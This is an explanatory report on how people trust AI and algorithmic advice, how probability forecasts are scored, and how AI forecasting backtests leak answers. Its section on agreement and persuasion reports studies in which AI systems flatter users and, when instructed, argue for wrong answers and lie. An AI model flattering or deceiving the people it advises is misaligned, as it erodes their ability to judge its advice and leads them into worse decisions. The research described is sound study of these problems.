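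In the attraction experiment, people gave human advice 0.12 less weight than advice from an algorithm. Logg and her co-authors had asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome, and on average they expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight.

These participants trusted the algorithm too little. A person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should usually move about halfway towards it, and should move further if the advice is an average of hundreds of estimates, as it was in the photograph task. That average was 163 pounds and the true answer was 164, but people moved less than halfway towards it even when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

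The two sets of findings are compatible. Nobody in the 2019 label experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

People's preference for algorithmic advice also weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

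### Which tasks people will leave to an AI

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, to compare preferences across many kinds of task. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when they both think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances.

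When both conditions held, people preferred AI, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.27. Otherwise they preferred humans, with a *d* of 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and lower about 64% of the time in the second. These are tendencies, and many people have the opposite preference.

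According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people are happy to leave fraud detection to AI, but in therapy and job interviews they want a human who can see what is distinctive about them. People also prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. So they may welcome an AI's forecast of the housing market but resist the same system's forecast of whether their own marriage will last.

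The framework concerns perceived capability, which can be wrong, so it predicts whom people will prefer but not whether that preference is justified. A group of coders rated capability and personalization for each situation, so the ratings are only a stand-in for what the original participants thought.

Whether people prefer human or AI advice also depends on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated health plans from an AI just as highly as plans from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt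 remote or had little personal relevance.

Qin and colleagues similarly found that appreciation was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. A survey in which people praise AI forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do with their savings. Logg's participants did act on algorithmic advice, but they were guessing a stranger's weight, which had little bearing on their own lives.

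Some of the apparent aversion may come from how researchers study it. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (*d* = −0.21). The effects were smaller in more realistic studies. They also argue that attitudes are changing quickly. This matters because their data cover two decades, and someone judging a crude product recommender in 2010 was in a very different situation from someone consulting a modern AI forecaster.

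### How errors on one task affect trust in another

The same chatbot may answer tax questions and forecast elections. People let its performance on one task affect how much they trust it on the other, even though that performance may be a poor guide.

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to act as farmers and predict how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For one crop, participants got a useful hint to ignore temperature and watch the wind. They got no hint for the other, which was much harder. They saw the AI's predictions and errors over 20 example rounds and 10 practice rounds. Then, in 10 paid rounds, they chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

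For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors reduced the share of easy predictions that people handed to the AI from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another, even though they should not have affected decisions about the easy crop.

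A mistake on one task can be a fair clue to a new system's general quality, but these participants didn't need that clue because they had already seen 30 results for the easy crop itself. They relied on the AI too little even before the spillover. Its predictions for that crop were off by about 2.5 units, compared with roughly 8 or 9 for their own.

Spillover could also go the other way. When the AI made errors on the easy crop, people sometimes became more willing to use it for the hard one, perhaps because the contrast made it look like a specialist. This improved their decisions, since the AI was still the best option available for the hard crop, but its errors on the easy crop were not a good reason to trust it more.

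The two versions of the experiment differed in how random noise affected the results. In one, it shifted every result by up to 5 units. In the other, it had no effect in 80% of rounds but could shift the rest by up to 27. The average shift was nearly the same, at about 2.5 and 2.7 units. There was moderate evidence that people handed over more of the hard predictions to the AI when every result was slightly noisy, although people who value exact hits might be expected to prefer the AI when it was perfect most of the time. Erlei and colleagues think the constant noise lowered people's confidence in themselves. Diminishing sensitivity to error may still have influenced people's choices, but how they rated their own chances mattered too.

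### Agreement, fluency and persuasion

The models in most of these experiments gave only numbers. Conversational advisors also give reasons, answer objections and often praise the user, all of which can raise trust without improving accuracy.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable AI. They also had more confidence that the sycophantic AI was capable and reliable, although agreement is not evidence of either.

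Suppose a founder thinks her product has a 50% chance of success, and her AI advisor predicts success for 90% of products that succeed and 90% of products that fail. Its prediction that hers will succeed is no evidence either way, so she should stay at 50%. If the advisor were instead right about 75% of successes and 75% of failures, the same prediction should move her to 75%. She can't tell from one conversation which kind of advisor she has.

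Weight of advice can't detect over-reliance when the advice matches a person's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. The estimate hasn't moved, but the person may have become much more certain of it and stopped looking for problems.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much a chatbot could mislead people. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. For some, the advisor was an AI that always argued for the right answer, and for others it was an AI that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers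 concluded that the two AIs were equally persuasive.

When there are only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Anyone who spotted the pattern could have chosen the opposite answer every time. But even people who realized that the advisor was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

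In another of these experiments, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. The AI may have argued better, so this doesn't show that people favour machines as such. Flattery was the strategy most closely correlated with success, but it may not have caused it.

These experiments exaggerate the danger of ordinary use in some ways. The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, and in the first two experiments they chose final questions that people were least sure about. They also asked about facts, not future events. However, people failed to tell good advisors from bad ones when they couldn't look up the answer, and someone who asks for a forecast usually can't look it up either.

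AI is persuasive partly because it can produce a polished case easily and quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI than after a neutral chat, compared with about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

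The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

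Being persuaded about a policy is not in itself over-reliance, since there may be no correct opinion to move towards. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. But a person who sells a house the day after a persuasive conversation can't undo the sale when the effect wears off. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a long list of reasons is a poor guide to whether a forecast is sound.

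### Getting people to use algorithms

Most attempts to correct people's trust in algorithms have aimed to increase it. One of the most successful approaches is to give people some control over the predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They knew that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use the model. That share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

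People who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles adjusted them by 4.7 on average. Human adjustments often make a good model's forecasts worse, but here the option to adjust also led more people to use the model. That benefit outweighed the harm, so people with the option predicted more accurately and earned more than those without it.

In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected people's willingness to use the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and kept their confidence in the model after it made errors. Over time, people made better forecasts when their adjustments were limited than when they were unlimited. Letting people make small adjustments therefore seems to bring most of the benefit.

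*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23). Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The most promising changes included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

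Neither of those methods depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 23 points on average, and one of the methods raises the share who use an algorithm from 32% to 75%. If the algorithm is off by 18 points, the average error falls from 21.4 to about 19.3. If it is off by 28 points, the same increase in use raises the average error from 24.6 to about 26.8. The method would look equally successful in both cases if an experiment measured only how many people used the algorithm.

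Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments in *Human Trust in AI* and argues that we can't tell from use alone whether people's reliance on AI is well calibrated. He adds that people who refuse to use AI aren't always misjudging its accuracy. Someone may accept that an algorithm predicts job performance well and still object to letting it decide who gets hired.

A better test of a remedy is whether people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a study with this aim, in which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) found that warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. The paper also cites evidence that people with private information weigh AI advice naively. A founder who knows that her main supplier is about to fail would probably learn more from a note on what the forecast left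 out than from hearing how many other founders trusted it.

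## How probability forecasts are scored

Nobody can tell whether people trust an AI forecaster too much or too little without measuring how good its forecasts are. A high number of correct answers, which most people would check first, doesn't always mean the forecasts are useful.

### The trouble with percent correct

Percent correct counts a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same "yes". Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. This forecaster scores 100%, but anyone who took the forecasts at face value would treat every question as nearly a coin toss.

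Forecasters can also get a high percentage of their forecasts right by predicting that rare events won't happen. If 2% of the companies in an industry go bankrupt each year, a forecaster who gives every company a 1% chance of bankruptcy is right about 98% of them and never warns anyone. A forecaster who gives 40% to the few companies in real trouble gets the same score, because 40% still counts as a prediction of no bankruptcy.

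### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far each probability was from what happened. It takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome and squares it:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by saying 50% every time. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, uses this score.

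Some publications use a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so always saying 50% gets 0.5. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which reports on a competition between systems that combined human and machine forecasts, uses this version, which runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0.3 is better than always saying 50% on this scale but worse on the 0-to-1 scale, so readers need to check which scale a publication uses.

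Squared probabilities are hard to picture on either scale. Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has therefore shown a Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right)$$

On this index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. An index of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of answers were correct. A forecaster who was right every time with forecasts of 51% and 49% would score only 51.

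### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating what they really believe. Some rules that look sensible aren't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six should say 17%, which would earn 0.72 points on average. But 5% would earn 0.80 and 0% would earn 0.83, so the rule encourages forecasters to overstate their confidence.

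Squaring the error removes this temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $f$. The event happens with probability $p$, for a score of $(1-f)^2$, and otherwise the score is $f^2$. The expected score is:

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change $p(1-p)$ by reporting a different number. The other term, $(f-p)^2$, is zero when $f$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report either 90% or 50%.

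If the rule used the plain error instead of its square, the expected score would be $p + f(1-2p)$. This is a straight line in $f$, so its lowest point is always at one end. A forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 100% for anything more likely than not and 0% for anything less likely.

Kučinskas and colleagues used this result to correct their earlier claim that the Brier Index was proper. On a single question, the index is just the absolute error, reversed so that higher scores are better. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the square root is taken after the squared errors are averaged. In their example with ten independent events that each had a 70% chance, the best forecast to report was already very close to 70%.

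Competitions can again tempt forecasters to exaggerate, because a prize for first place rewards an unusually good result more than a good average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulates ten-question tournaments in which some skilled forecasters take the question closest to 50% and randomly change their answer to 0% or 100%. If the event really has a 50% chance, the honest answer is certain to score 0.25, while the exaggerated answer scores either 0 (the best) or 1 (the worst). Exaggerating makes the forecaster's expected score worse, but half the time it improves their average across the ten questions by 0.025, which could be enough to win a close contest.

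### How two proper scores treat a confident miss

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is $\ln f$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't. A perfect forecast gets 0 and every other forecast gets a negative number, so higher is better.

The log score is proper too. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and reports $f$, the expected score is $p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$. Its slope with respect to $f$ is $p/f - (1-p)/(1-f)$, which is zero only when $f$ equals $p$.

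The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who is confident and wrong is penalized only slightly more for being even more confident. The log score's penalty has no limit. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if the event happens and loses them 2.3 if it doesn't. A single forecast of 0% for an event that happened would permanently ruin a forecaster's record, so the site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

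The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds slightly less to the expected penalty than saying 51% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the log score, it adds about 70 times as much as the 51% forecast does. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with serious consequences.

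Because the log score penalizes confident misses so heavily, a few of them can decide a ranking, even if they came from misreading a question's resolution rule. The Brier score is steadier on everyday questions, but the log score is better at exposing a forecaster who assigns a very low probability to a real danger.

### Taking the Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts:

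$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

To calculate them, a scorer groups together all forecasts that gave the same probability. Suppose $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts gave the probability $f_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of those events happened. If $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happened, then:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

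Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how much the groups differ in how often their events happened, and the formula subtracts it because more discrimination is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen. Many papers, including *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), call calibration error "reliability", so a lower "reliability" is better in those papers.

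Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve yes. Forecaster A says 20% every time. Forecaster B says 60% on 20 questions, of which 12 resolve yes, and 10% on the other 80, of which 8 resolve yes. Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups as B but exaggerates, saying 90% instead of 60% and 1% instead of 10%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
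| Discrimination | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.144 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.57 |

The uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for everyone. A is perfectly calibrated but treats every question alike, so A's Brier score stays at 0.16. B is also perfectly calibrated and gets credit for discrimination:

$$\frac{20\,(0.6-0.2)^2 + 80\,(0.1-0.2)^2}{100} = 0.04$$

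This lowers B's Brier score to 0.12, 25% below A's. The gap between them is much smaller when measured by percent correct. A gets 80% just by leaning towards "no" on every question, and B gets 84%. C also gets 84%, despite being far too confident.

C ranks ahead of A on the Brier score but last on the log score, mainly because eight events happened after C gave them a 1% chance. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the two can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score can hide overconfidence when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones well. The decomposition shows C's overconfidence, which readers could correct by treating C's 90% as 60% and C's 1% as 10%.

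Discrimination in this formula doesn't depend on whether the forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't. This forecaster has the highest possible discrimination, but a calibration error and a Brier score of 1.

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who knows only how often events of this kind happen. B did better than that, so the term is not the same as irreducible uncertainty. In simulated worlds, researchers can work out the true probability of an event and measure how much of a score was avoidable. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks AI models about such worlds, for example whether any city will be destroyed, and scores them by their excess Brier score, the part that a forecaster who knew the true probability would have avoided.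 This is the $(f-p)^2$ in the earlier derivation.

Forecasters rarely stick to the same few probabilities, so scorers usually group similar ones into bins before calculating the parts of the Brier score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, uses ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. For each agent's 350 forecasts, the parts add up to within about 0.002 of the actual Brier score.

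### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Brier scores depend heavily on the questions asked. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) examined forecasts by seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model.

A forecaster with no insight can therefore score very well on easy questions. On a set where only 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time gets 0.0475, far better than B's 0.12. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the same objection, that a person's "expertise" as measured by an average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast.

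The safest solution is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered. The uncertainty term is then the same for both and cancels out, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* subtracts one model's score from the other's on each shared question and averages the differences. It drops questions that either model failed to answer, because the failures aren't random and any substitute for a missing answer would favour one model.

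ForecastBench originally filled in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets and with 50% on the rest. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that using the crowd's forecast might seem too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to anyone who copied it from the market's website.

When forecasters share few questions, a scorer needs some way to judge how hard each question was. A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

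$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{reference Brier score}}$$

B's skill score is 25% against the base rate but 52% against always saying 50%, so a skill score means little unless readers know the reference. It is also safer to calculate skill from average scores than question by question. If the reference forecast was 2% and the forecaster said 5% for an event that didn't happen, both were nearly right, but the forecaster's skill score on that question is −525%.

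*FutureSim* (2026) uses the name "Brier skill score" differently. It replays past news to AI agents, which can list possible answers and give each a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on those answers. In the paper's example, the Seattle Seahawks win the Super Bowl. An agent that gave the Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% scores 0.725. An agent that gave the Chiefs 55% and the Seahawks only 15% scores below zero, which is worse than not answering.

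### Peer scores

A peer score uses the other forecasters as the reference. On Metaculus, it is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their peer scores are +38, −5 and −33. Apart from rounding, the scores always add up to zero, because the difference between any two people's log scores raises one person's peer score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

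Comparing forecasters with others who answered the same question accounts for its difficulty, but it makes the score depend on who the others are. A score of +10 among professionals may reflect more skill than +30 among beginners. Metaculus's Baseline score instead compares each forecaster with a fixed forecast that gives every possible answer the same probability, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions.

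Timing matters too, because forecasting an election is easier the night before than a year ahead. Metaculus normally averages a person's score over the whole time a question is open, and scores any time before their first forecast as zero. Someone who gives no forecast on the first of five days, then 40%, 70%, 70% and 80%, gets an average Baseline score of +27 if the event happens. If a question settles early, the remaining days also score zero. Without that rule, people could raise their scores on questions such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030. Such a question can settle early only as "yes", so they could forecast close to 100% at first and lower their forecast near the deadline.

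A spot score uses only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus compares its bots with professional forecasters using head-to-head spot peer scores on shared questions. This removes differences in the questions, the timing and the other forecasters, but it works only if both sides answer the same questions at about the same time.

### Difficulty-adjusted scores

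AI companies release new models every few months, and paying experts to answer every new set of questions is expensive. ForecastBench therefore needs to compare forecasters who may have no questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the solution that the Forecasting Research Institute adopted, a Brier score that adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the formula for each question:

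$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{difficulty of the question} + \text{average difficulty}$$

For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance, a forecaster gives it 40%, and it happens. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.36 is poor, but the market's is 0.49, so the forecaster gains 0.13 before the average difficulty is added back. If the market had given the event 95% and the forecaster 85%, the forecaster's score would be an excellent 0.0225, but still 0.02 worse than the market's 0.0025.

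Other ForecastBench questions come from datasets on subjects such as inflation and armed conflict, and have no market price. For these, the Institute estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. It fits a statistical model in which each forecaster has an ability and each question has a difficulty, using the values that best match all the scores. If everyone answered the same questions, the adjustment would change all their averages by the same amount, so, as *Beyond Brier* notes, their ranking would stay the same.

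The Institute tested the method in simulations, where each forecaster's true ability is known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, reports how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true ability |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
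| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The plain Brier score is still quite useful, but it ranks many forecasters wrongly. The Institute was testing its own method, and simulated forecasters may be simpler than real ones. However, its scenarios included questions whose difficulty for the market was a poor guide to their difficulty for forecasters, and the adjustment should be weakest on those questions.

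Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's Brier score worsened by only about two-thirds as much as the market's. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market if they receive more of the questions that markets find hard. The effect was smaller among strong forecasters. When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions that superforecasters had answered, their score relative to the market changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179 (negative means better than the market).

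In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment objects that comparisons between superforecasters and the latest AI systems are extrapolated, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering others. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is sound. Bastani and colleagues themselves say that GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, and that the comparison relied entirely on models released in between.

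The published index can also change when nobody's performance has. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and their score relative to the market stayed the same. The index fell because its formula includes the average difficulty of the questions, which had risen. Comparing two forecasters on the same day's leaderboard is therefore safer than comparing today's index with last spring's.

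The way testers choose questions can distort scores in ways that these adjustments may not correct. Suppose events of a certain kind have a 10% chance on average, but a tester picks cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. *ForecastBench-Sim* shows that a forecaster who knows the usual rate, but not how the tester chose the cases, would then have an excess Brier score of about 0.24. Someone who always says 50% would get a better score, about 0.08, despite knowing less about the world.

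### Scoring numbers and ranges

When a forecast is a range, a good score has to discourage ranges that are too wide as well as ranges that miss the true value. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the true value and the nearest end.

Suppose one forecaster says that a company will deliver 390,000 to 410,000 cars, and another says 360,000 to 440,000. Lower scores are better. If the company delivers 405,000, both ranges contain the result, so each score is the width of the range, and the first forecaster does better with 20,000 against 80,000. If it delivers 420,000, the first forecaster's score rises to 120,000 (20,000 for the width and 100,000 for missing by 10,000 cars), and the second forecaster does better with 80,000.

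The weighted interval score combines the scores for several predicted ranges with the error of the median estimate. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses it for numeric questions and divides it by the size of the true value, so that a question about billions of dollars doesn't outweigh one about percentages. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to forecasts that give a full probability distribution. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute difference between that number and the true value.

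Metaculus scores numeric questions with a log score, which depends only on how much probability a forecaster placed at the actual result. Unlike the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), it gives no credit for probability placed close to that result.

An AI model that is good at estimating the probability of an event isn't necessarily good at forecasting a quantity. In the June 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, some models ranked well on the Brier score but lower on CRPS, which scores numerical forecasts. Someone who wants a sales forecast should therefore be wary of a leaderboard based only on yes-or-no questions.

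### Errors that matter to the user

All these scores measure the distance between forecasts and outcomes, not whether a forecaster's reasons were sound. An ordinary average also gives a question about a film's opening weekend the same weight as one about a war.

Above all, probability scores don't reflect which errors would harm the user most. The Brier score is 0.49 both when a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a flood that happens and when the forecaster gives a 70% chance to one that doesn't. For someone with a full cellar, the first error could ruin everything in it, while the second wastes an afternoon moving boxes.

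The best forecaster for a particular person can therefore differ from the one with the best score. Suppose each of the 100 questions that A, B and C answered is about a possible $100 loss, which a $5 precaution would prevent. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a loss is above 5%. Someone who follows A or B takes it every time and spends $500, so B's better forecasts save no money. Someone who follows C skips it on the 80 questions that C gave 1%, suffers eight losses and pays $900 in total. C has a better Brier score than A, but following C costs nearly twice as much.

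If the precaution costs $30 instead, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 30%. Someone who follows A never takes it and loses $2,000, while someone who follows B or C pays $1,400. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, recommends graphing calibration, discrimination and economic value separately, which would let a user see where C's forecasts are safe to act on.

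## How a track record can mislead, and what should be disclosed

A company can calculate its Brier score correctly and still publish a misleading record. Its system may have had access to the answers, or the company may have tested fifty systems and reported only the best. Readers can't detect either problem from the score alone, so they need to know how the company got it.

### When a backtest contains the answers

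A live test records forecasts before the outcomes exist, so a developer who wants to know how well a system predicts events a year ahead has to wait a year. Many developers therefore run backtests, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes the tester already knows. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in a day, but it measures forecasting only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information about the outcomes reaches the system.

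Sometimes the choice of test questions reveals the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because only a no could be known by then. In one set of backtest questions, at least 3.8% had settled early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already settled. Testers can avoid this by using only questions that could have settled either way by the date of the test.

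Questions written from old news articles are worse, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions like this, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of new four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

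Search results can also contain the outcome. Testers usually limit searches to pages from before a certain date, but pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this with 393 settled questions. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose page linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. An omission could also hint at the outcome, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

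Searches with Google's date filter on returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. The researchers then gave pages to an AI model for 93 questions where Google had returned such a page. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. These were the worst affected questions, so the effect on a whole backtest would be smaller.

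Search services built for AI systems have the same problem. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four services returned while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches after the questions had settled. The later results, though filtered by date, practically stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of 60 questions, depending on the service. An AI model scored 0.224 with results that one service had returned at the time, and between 0.080 and 0.194 with the later ones. They therefore propose replaying the saved results in every later test. Saving results at the time also deals with a subtler form of leakage. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned pages about US politics because today's search engine ranks old pages using associations that people formed later.

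The model itself is a third possible source of leaked outcomes. Language models learn from text written up to a "training cutoff", and may have memorized anything that happened before then. Testers often tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, or ask what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts about US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar figures. On the facts that were hard to guess from the previous month's value or the usual outcome, GPT-5 chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. But when asked whether it knew the facts, it answered yes for only 38%, and it got 61% right among those for which it answered no. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

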